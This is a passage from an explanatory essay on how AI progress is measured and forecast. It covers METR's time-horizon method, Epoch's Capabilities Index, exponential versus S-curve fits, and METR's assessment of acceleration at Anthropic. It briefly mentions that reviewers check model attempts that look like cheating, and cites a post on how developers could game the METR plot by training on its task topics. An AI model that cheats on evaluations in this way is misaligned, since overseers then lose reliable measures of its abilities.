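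If the learning-curve objection is right, a benchmark's record should rise quickly after release and then slow down. On ARC-AGI-3, the record rose slowly at first and then quickly, which can happen on a very hard test even when ability grows steadily. A line fitted to the spring scores of 0.37% and 0.43% would have predicted about 1% for November, but the Standard record that month was 81.2%. On ARC-AGI-1, scores stayed low for five years before they jumped.

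Reported scores on SWE-bench rose more steadily, by about three points a month both from October 2023 to August 2024 and from then until November 2025. But more than half of the first rise came from the switch to the repaired questions. Excluding this change, scores rose more slowly in the first period than in the second, even though people were learning most about harnesses during the first. For FrontierMath Tier 4, we can't tell how the pace of progress changed from only a launch score and a score from 14 months later.

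Growth in the ARC-AGI-3 record eventually slowed, from almost six points a week between late July and early September to about two points a week from then until November. The later pace is still less than half the earlier one after converting the scores to logits to allow for the ceiling, though this correction is rough because the scores measure efficiency. The comparison uses only three models from two companies, so the timing of their releases could explain the slowdown.

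## Measures built for long trends: the time horizon and the capabilities index

Individual AI benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a trend over several years. METR's 50% time horizon and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) avoid this problem by placing easy and hard tests on one scale. METR's series goes back to 2019 and has risen faster in recent years than in earlier ones, the reverse of what happened in athletics. The series is least reliable at its two ends, because the values for the oldest models depend on tasks lasting seconds and those for the newest depend on a small number of very long tasks.

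### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

METR first pays professionals to do each task and times them to measure how long it takes a human. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. A review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper by Thomas Kwa and colleagues that introduced the measure, adds that METR paid them extra for speed or success. An attempt failed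 if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or took more than eight hours.

METR leaves out failed human attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. A typical task had about four human attempts. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

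METR then tests each AI model on the same tasks. It chooses a harness using a small separate set of tasks and runs the model six to eight times on each task in the main suite. Software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check any attempts that look like cheating.

The next step turns these results into one number per model. If t is the human time for a task and p is the model's chance of success, METR assumes that

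p / (1 − p) = (h/t)^β

This is a logistic curve with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis. Fitting it means finding the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. On a task of length h, the right-hand side equals 1 and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

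With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, values close to METR's result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the chance of success is 98% on a one-minute task, 70% on a three-hour task and 30% on a 48-hour task. The same curve gives an 80% time horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 1 hour 11 minutes.

Finally, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons:

log₂ h = a + d/D

Here d is the model's release date, counted in days, and D is the doubling time. Release dates enter only at this last step. Nguyen and Fithian stress that the exponential growth is therefore a finding about the data rather than something the earlier steps assume.

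A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long a system can work alone, and the system usually finishes much faster. The even chance of success applies to two-hour tasks overall, not to each one. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. The human times are for someone new to the work, such as a recent hire, and an engineer who already knew the code would be quicker.

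Horizons also differ by field. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa reports that they are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen.

### How the capabilities index combines benchmarks

The ECI uses no human times. Epoch estimates it with item response theory, treating each benchmark as a single exam question that a model can get partly right. The formula is the earlier one for exam questions, with C for ability and D for difficulty, plus a slope s for each benchmark:

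score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores climb from low to high over a narrow range of ability.

| Model | Easy test (D = 0, s = 1) | Hard test (D = 3, s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model (C = 2) | 88% | 12% |
| Later model (C = 4) | 98% | 88% |

The later model gains 10 points on one test and 76 on the other, but both gains reflect the same two units of ability.

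Because Epoch's index doesn't require human completion times, it can include many more benchmarks than METR's measure can, but an ECI score means little except in comparison with another. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives a rule of thumb for converting between the two measures. Among the models that METR tested, about five ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. If that holds, a steady yearly rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

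Combining benchmarks weakens the learning-curve objection in one respect. If teams find a much better harness for one test, only that test's score rises, so the index moves less than it would if it were based on that test alone. But combining benchmarks does not help if developers train models on the general kinds of question that benchmarks use, because that raises many scores at once.

### The earliest models

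METR scored OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) on single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files contains a program. The current suite has 66 of these short tasks, and METR timed people on them differently from the longer tasks.

The resulting horizons were 2 seconds for GPT-2, 9 seconds for GPT-3 and 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, released in 2022. All three values come from METR's original suite. When METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out these three because running them would have required significant changes to the software that lets models use tools. Any trend that starts in 2019 therefore combines results from two versions of the test.

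Kwa concedes that the uncertainty is very wide without the short tasks, and that these tasks are of lower quality than some easy benchmarks, such as the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. But he argues that the long-run slope changes little whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

A rough calculation supports him. Between GPT-2 in February 2019 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon rose from 2 seconds to about 12 hours. That is 14.4 doublings in seven years, or one every 178 days. If GPT-2's horizon had been half a second, the doubling time would be 156 days, and at three seconds it would be 185 days. A sixfold difference in the starting value changes the doubling time by only about a month because the series covers such a large range.

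Leaving out the early models altogether has a larger effect. The table gives METR's doubling times from January 2026 and the yearly growth they imply.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Without the models from before 2023, the doubling time is a third shorter. The recent rate depends on how the analyst splits the data. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, for example, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, a doubling time of 110 days, compared with about threefold before 2024.

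A later starting date gave Downey a shallower line for the men's marathon, because it left out the rapid early gains, but it gives a steeper line for AI time horizons.

### Extending the recent trend backward

METR built its tasks years after GPT-2 came out and then tested GPT-2 on them, so the result can be used to check backward extrapolation.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a horizon of 3.5 minutes, or 210 seconds. GPT-2 had come out 1,489 days earlier. At one doubling every 89 days, that is 16.7 doublings, a factor of about 109,000. The implied horizon for GPT-2 is

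210 / 109,000 ≈ 0.002 seconds

The measured value is 2 seconds, about a thousand times longer than the extrapolated two thousandths of a second. People cannot do any task that quickly, so the extrapolated figure has no practical meaning. The next table shows the same calculation for the other early models and the slower rates.

| Model | Measured | At 196 days | At 131 days | At 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
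| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 2 s | 1.1 s | 0.08 s | 0.002 s |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 9 s | 5.7 s | 0.95 s | 0.07 s |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 36 s | 58 s | 31 s | 12 s |

The 196-day rate comes within a factor of two for each model, but METR used these models to estimate that rate, so the agreement is not independent evidence for it. The 131-day rate does well for GPT-3.5, which came a year before GPT-4, but is off by a factor of 25 for GPT-2. Uncertainty about GPT-2's horizon cannot explain the error of the 89-day rate, because even a true horizon of half a second would be more than 200 times the extrapolated value.

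The backward half of the learning-curve objection is therefore right that the recent slope should not be extended to earlier years. But its explanation does not fit here, because the misleading slope comes from the latest years. In athletics, it came from the first years of an event, when competitors were still learning the event.

The forward half of the learning-curve objection fails on this series. A line through GPT-2 and GPT-4 alone has a doubling time of 222 days. Extended to February 2026, it predicts a horizon of about an hour and a half for Claude Opus 4.6, while METR's estimate was about 12 hours. Someone who thought the early slope was too steep and lowered it would have underestimated the horizon by even more.

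### An easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's fit assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 on all 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible smooth curve, and used the same curve for every model.

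The curve is nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A typical 30-minute task in the suite is barely more difficult for AI than a typical 2-minute one. So a model's horizon can rise from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To check that the bend was not an artifact of the fit, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups. They predicted each group's results from the other four and compared the predictions with those of a straight-line fit. On average, both of their statistical models predicted better than the straight line on all twelve measures. Much of the advantage came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from around GPT-4. For some of these AI models, the new estimate fell outside METR's original 95% interval.

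The GPT-4-era values are hard to interpret because, in the flat stretch, a small gain in ability is enough to move a model from 4-minute to 15-minute tasks. This makes GPT-4's 3.5 minutes a less reliable starting point for any extrapolation, though not by enough to explain a thousandfold error.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and rescaled these estimates to METR's chart. The rescaled estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's straight-line assumption smooths over the flat stretch, so its chart may be a better record of general ability on these tasks than of literal task length. That would make it more like the ECI, despite its time labels.

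### Corrections and uncertain human times

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the success curves. The fitting procedure had penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve tends to cross 50% too late for a strong model and too early for a weak one, so the penalty had slightly exaggerated the trend. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to about 12 hours.

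In a note for METR later that month, Alexander Barry tried other reasonable ways to fit the curves. The horizon estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and about 2 at 80%. When he changed all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing those failures made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

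A few tasks can also change the result substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from RE-Bench, five machine-learning research tasks on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

Barry was least certain about the human times. He compared repeated attempts at the same tasks and found that 80% of individual times were within a factor of about three of the true length. For estimates made without timing anyone, the factor was about four. Averaging four successful attempts at a task should bring 80% of the results within a factor of about 1.6.

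Random errors of this kind bias the top of the scale upward, because tasks whose recorded times are too high are overrepresented among those with the longest times. A model that solves these tasks gets credit for longer tasks than it completed.

To estimate the size of this bias, Barry added more random error to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extended that relationship back to zero error. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method itself extrapolates beyond the data, and he could not rule out a true reduction anywhere between zero and 60%. The estimates for models before Opus 4.5 changed little.

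Even large errors of this kind would leave most of the recent trend intact. The March correction and the adjustment for uncertain times together cut Opus 4.6's horizon almost in half, which removes about one doubling. At the 89-day rate, the horizon doubles about eight times in two years. If the horizons of the newest models in the January series were overestimated by as much, the doubling time since 2024 would rise to roughly 100 days. It would reach 196 days only if the newest horizons were overestimated by a factor of about 22 relative to those of early 2024.

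The 80% horizons are less settled. Most of Barry's alternative fits raised them. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, concludes that they are about ten times too high, because METR's model ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. But correcting for this lowers the whole series, and Moss estimates it changes forecast dates by no more than about a year. He also warns that his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as known.

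### Criticism of the tasks and the people

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the time horizon provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. One of his objections is that the tasks are unrealistic, and he cites differences from real work listed in METR's own paper. Software scores every task, which excludes work that requires judgement about what a good result would be. The tasks do not involve interacting with other people or AI systems. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalise a single mistake.

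Witkin also objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. He responded on Transformer, which published his essay, to the defence that other benchmarks show similar trends. He said those benchmarks share the same faults: many use guessed human times, their tasks are also unrealistic, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. If the benchmarks do share these faults, their agreement is weak confirmation of the trend.

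METR accepts many of these points about the level of the horizons. In its explanation of the method, it says that AI systems did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Kwa agrees that top engineers would be faster than the people METR hired and estimates that different conventions for human times could shift the horizons by more than a quarter.

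Kwa's main defence is that if every person in the sample were twice as slow as they should be, every horizon would be twice as long, but the slope of the trend, and therefore the doubling time, would stay the same. Only an error that changes with task length can affect the doubling time, and the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. An error that grew from nothing on the shortest tasks to a factor of two on the longest would change the doubling time by about 8%.

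This is a good answer to the complaint about the sample for the long-run trend, but it is less secure for the last few years, where the trend depends on the long tasks. Kwa notes a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort how much progress appeared to speed up in 2025. METR's average also leaves out failed attempts, which pushes the other way, because a failure after seven hours suggests a long task.

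The slope argument does not resolve the complaint about realism. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, and this works best when software can check the answer. Kwa acknowledges that developers could also train models on any task METR can score automatically. If models improve faster on checkable tasks than on other work, the trend on METR's suite will overstate how fast they improve on that other work, even if the human times are accurate.

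Company data give some support to this concern. Naam compares METR-style projections with data on how AI performs in real work at Google and OpenAI. At 80% success, models could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after an allowance for ambiguous or impossible requests. Horizons projected from the ECI were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam notes that specialists may work up to ten times faster than the general programmers whose times METR uses, which would account for only part of the difference. The comparison is rough because it sets projected horizons against real ones, and because employees choose which tasks to hand over.

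The tasks may also be so few that training on their topics can distort the results. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's earlier suite had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. The topics were public, so a company could improve its result by training on them, perhaps unintentionally. A commenter replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on the preceding six years and on similar trends in other data. This evidence supports the long trend but does not make the latest values more reliable.

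### Too few long tasks

METR can estimate a model's time horizon accurately only if its test suite includes tasks that the model usually fails. By early 2026, such tasks were running out. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little basis for an upper limit on the model's time horizon. The 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

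The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart. That equals almost eleven months of progress with a doubling time of 89 days, or nearly two years with one of 196 days. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more certain, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. But Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. Cotra, who works at METR, likewise did not take the 12-hour figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She noted that the longest tasks are the fewest, and that their human completion times are the most likely to be guesses.

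On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. This model was the last point on the original chart. The horizon itself has no ceiling, but the tasks limit what can be measured, as the maximum score does on an ordinary benchmark. A model that could do week-long projects and one that could do month-long projects might both pass nearly everything in the suite.

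Longer tasks would remove this limit, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume in advance that task difficulty will keep rising in step with the logarithm of the time humans take. Beyond 30 hours, difficulty could level off again, making horizons rise sharply with little gain in ability, or it could climb steeply, making them appear to stall.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version of its time horizon measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring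 judgement than at coding.

Two of the new tasks illustrate the difference. In one, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

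## Which curve fits: exponential growth, a plateau or acceleration

METR's time horizons appear to have grown roughly exponentially. But *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the same kind of data and argued that a plateau was just as plausible. Other researchers found that progress had sped up. Later models soon passed the ceiling of the simplest S-curve, so that version of the plateau was wrong. A version in which one technology takes over from another is harder to rule out, because it predicts periods of acceleration as well as an eventual plateau.

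### The case for a plateau

Ge and colleagues start from the idea that new technologies tend to improve very fast. This is the closest published counterpart in AI to the learning-curve objection, although it concerns a new technology rather than a new test. The technology is reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. Developers train a reasoning model to work through a problem step by step before it answers.

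On this account, AI ability first grew exponentially because developers used more data and built larger models. Those gains faded as further scaling became too expensive, but gains from reasoning kept overall ability growing. If those gains also level off and nothing replaces them, exponential growth will end.

Ge and colleagues used METR's horizons for 15 models, each the best available at its release, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They first fitted a single logistic curve. Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, so by their estimate the steepest growth was already over. METR's original paper had put the inflection point of such a curve far in the future.

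Their second model separates the two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability a model has without reasoning, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. Base and reasoning each follow a logistic curve over time. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile forecasts of it were. They did not claim to have shown that a plateau was coming.

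### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

Ge and colleagues reached a different conclusion from METR partly because the two groups measured errors differently. METR's trend line minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while the single logistic curve minimises squared errors in minutes. The table shows how much each method penalises three possible misses. Errors in the last column are in doublings, so a prediction twice the true value counts as 1.

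| Miss | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: 1 minute instead of 2 seconds | 0.9 | 24 |
| GPT-4: 7 minutes instead of 3.5 | 12 | 1 |
| GPT-5: 151 minutes instead of 137 | 188 | 0.02 |

When errors are measured in minutes, a 10% miss on GPT-5 counts about 200 times as much as a thirtyfold miss on GPT-2. A curve fitted this way therefore depends almost entirely on the few models from 2025, while a fit to the logarithms uses the whole series.

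Least squares works best when every point has about the same uncertainty, and horizons come much closer to that in logarithms than in minutes. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 60 hours wide, while even a large relative error for GPT-2 amounts to a few seconds. Fitting in minutes therefore gives the most weight to the values that METR knows least precisely, though it is a reasonable choice for someone who wants to know how much longer the tasks are getting.

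The choice of curve also affects what counts as slowing down. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate has already halved by the inflection point, even though the horizon is then gaining the most minutes per month. If the single logistic curve were right, METR's logarithmic chart should have clearly flattened by mid-2025.

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their errors in minutes:

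| Curve | Mean squared error | Square root, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Base and reasoning, both splines | 512 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 |

The single logistic curve has an unfair advantage here, because it is the only one fitted to minimise this error. METR fitted its line to logarithms, and Ge and colleagues fitted the three two-part models to passes and failures on individual tasks.

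The last row shows how much the fitting method matters. The two-part exponential model becomes a single exponential when its reasoning term is close to zero, so it could have matched METR's curve almost exactly. Its error is more than eight times as large because of the way Ge and colleagues fitted it rather than its shape.

All five errors also come from the 15 models used to fit the curves, which favours curves with more parameters. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call for using later data to choose between the forecasts.

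### A ceiling that later models passed

The paper doesn't state the ceiling of its single logistic curve, but the inflection date implies one, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes in August 2025, two months after that point. The curve must have been lower in June, so its ceiling was probably below about four and a half hours. A logistic curve with the same inflection date and a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours fits the horizons about as closely as the paper's curve.

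Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in the same month as the last model in Ge and colleagues' data. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, the same one Ge and colleagues used. That estimate is above the ceiling their curve implies, but it is too uncertain to refute the curve on its own. METR's interval extended past 20 hours, which METR attributed to having too few test results.

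Much stronger evidence came in February 2026, the month the paper appeared, when METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. METR used the newer suite, which gives some models longer horizons than the original one. Barry's adjustment for errors in the human times lowers the estimate to 7 hours 38 minutes, which is still about twice the implied ceiling. The newsletter post *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview later reached roughly 16 hours.

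The two-part model is harder to refute. Ge and colleagues say its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. An exponential that starts at GPT-5's 137 minutes and doubles every seven months reaches almost seven hours by then. Reasoning would be at half its ceiling and base ability well past its inflection point, so the horizon could roughly double again before levelling off at perhaps 14 hours.

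Opus 4.6 was already close to that level five months before the projected date, and Mythos Preview passed it, so progress was faster than the model predicted. But the case against this ceiling is weaker because the adjusted estimate for Opus 4.6 is well below 14 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

This leaves the conditional claim that growth will level off unless another breakthrough arrives. Ge and colleagues leave it to others to judge how likely a breakthrough is. Their claim is difficult to test because its defenders can credit any further growth to a new breakthrough. A fair test would require them to say in advance what counts as one.

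### How S-curves combine

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a series of technologies that multiply one another's effects. Suppose there are k technologies, each following a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and their inflection points are α units of time apart, with α at least 2. The combined ability at time x is

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × ... × σ(x − kα)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the standard logistic curve. Before time zero, f grows in proportion to e^(kx). From then until the last inflection point, it is roughly

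exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

After the last inflection point, f stays between 1/4 and 1.

Each curve grows at a nearly constant percentage rate well before its inflection point, then stops adding growth. For example, with three widely spaced curves, the combined growth rate is about 3 at first, then 2, then 1, and finally close to zero. Ge and colleagues describe the middle phase as exponential growth with a shrinking base.

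A product of logistic curves can only bend downward on a logarithmic chart, because its logarithm is the sum of the curves' logarithms, and the logarithm of a logistic curve never bends upward. METR's series did bend upward, as its shorter doubling time since 2024 shows. The theorem therefore cannot explain why growth sped up, though it may describe how growth ends.

The two-part model can, because of the 1 in (1 + γ₂ × reasoning). Before reasoning exists, the expression equals 1, so it has no effect. The next table shows it at equal time steps, with γ₂ set to 20 and base ability held constant.

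| Step | Reasoning, as a share of its ceiling | Multiplier on base ability | Growth since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.4 | |
| 2 | 12% | 3.4 | 2.5-fold |
| 3 | 50% | 11.0 | 3.3-fold |
| 4 | 88% | 18.6 | 1.7-fold |
| 5 | 98% | 20.6 | 1.1-fold |

A forecaster looking at the first three steps would see exponential growth at a rising rate, just before growth slowed sharply. This form of the learning-curve objection is consistent with the upward bend in METR's series, unlike the simple form. It also implies that a recent acceleration is no evidence against a plateau.

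### Four curves with different forecasts

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss tested which growth curves the data could rule out. He estimated each AI model's ability from its passes and failures, then fitted four curves to ability over time. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, and a quadratic curve to growth that keeps speeding up. The third was a power law, which can bend either way, and the fourth was an S-curve with a ceiling on ability.

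All four fitted about equally well, including on a measure that estimates how well a model would predict results left out of the fit, but their forecasts were very different. The table gives Moss's average dates for a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years of human work, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
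| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

Switching from the straight line to the quadratic curve moves the one-month date forward by ten months and the 125-year date forward by more than two and a half years. Each interval depends on its own curve being correct. A forecaster who cannot choose among the first three curves has to allow for any date from mid-2028 to late 2033 for the 125-year horizon, and one who takes the S-curve seriously also has to allow that AI may never reach that horizon.

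The power-law fit is informative because it could have shown growth slower or faster than exponential, and it favoured faster growth. That counts against a steady slowdown, but not against an S-curve, which steepens before its inflection point. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The data hardly changed his initial assumptions about that date, so they don't support any particular date.

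The starting date of the data also mattered. Moss's main analysis used only models measured on the newer suite, and METR's Thomas Kwa replied that most of the curves would not fit the older models. He guessed that a straight line or a slightly steepening power law would best fit the full period. Moss then refitted the curves to all the models and again found little difference in fit. But the models from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, put a visible kink in the series that is hard to fit with a single smooth curve.

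### Epoch's tests for acceleration

Epoch AI had found a similar break in its Capabilities Index, where the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) then tested four measures for acceleration: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined score from several mathematics benchmarks, and a score from the programming benchmark WeirdML V2.

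Epoch used repeated hindcasts to compare eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. It fitted the curves to the early part of each series, scored their predictions of later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the following six months.

The evidence for acceleration was strong on the first three measures. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, predicted these measures best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly steepening curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate.

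Epoch also considered whether companies had started releasing models more often, which can look like faster progress, much as extra competitors steepen a record series. It filled in daily values between record models, and separately looked only at the main numbered releases of three companies. Neither check changed the overall conclusion.

This is better evidence than a good fit to past data, but none of the eight curves was an S-curve, so the test compared steady progress with acceleration and not with a plateau. The earliest hindcasts also start in 2024, before OpenAI had released a reasoning model, when a forecaster could not have known to draw a separate line for such models. The pair of lines describes what happened well, but that does not show that anyone could have predicted the break.

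A single straight line fitted WeirdML V2 best, with no acceleration. On this benchmark, a model has only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on such conditions. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

If Epoch is right about the cause, the acceleration partly reflects which tasks developers have learned to train for. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Naam's data on real work also support this explanation. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

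### Anthropic's models since October 2025

The strongest claim of acceleration so far concerns one company, Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times.

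The main public evidence for acceleration comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. After October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends partly on unreleased models. Three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it adds newer, unreleased models.

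METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and without certain models. Almost every version gave a figure of about two, according to 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on AI risk. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

The most serious objection is that a single jump can look like a steeper slope. 80,000 Hours reports that the philosopher Toby Ord points out that Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much larger training run, which usually gives a one-off gain. Allowing for that gain, he estimates a speed-up by a factor of about 1.4. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data quite well.

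The difference matters mainly for forecasts. METR's trend after the break is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before it. In the table, each jump is sized to give the same total gain in the first year.

| Reading | One-off jump | Gain in first year, including jump | Gain in second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 1.9 times as steep | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| Jump, then 1.63 times | 4 | 29 | 25 |
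| Jump, then 1.4 times | 8 | 29 | 21 |
| Jump, then the old slope | 14 | 29 | 15 |

With a year of noisy scores, the first three rows are hard to tell apart. METR's analysis is evidence against the last row, in which the only change was the jump.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the test scores. But Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team.

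Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders still can't verify the figure.

METR is even less certain about the cause. It is confident that training compute, the amount of computing used to train models, had not started growing faster. Its best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People can be much faster at their own tasks without the whole company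 speeding up as much.

According to METR, the true acceleration could be lower than its estimate because the index mostly covers tasks that software can check, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress afterwards look like a speed-up. It could also be higher, because some growth rates seemed to have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated practical improvements.

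### A new trend or a new learning curve

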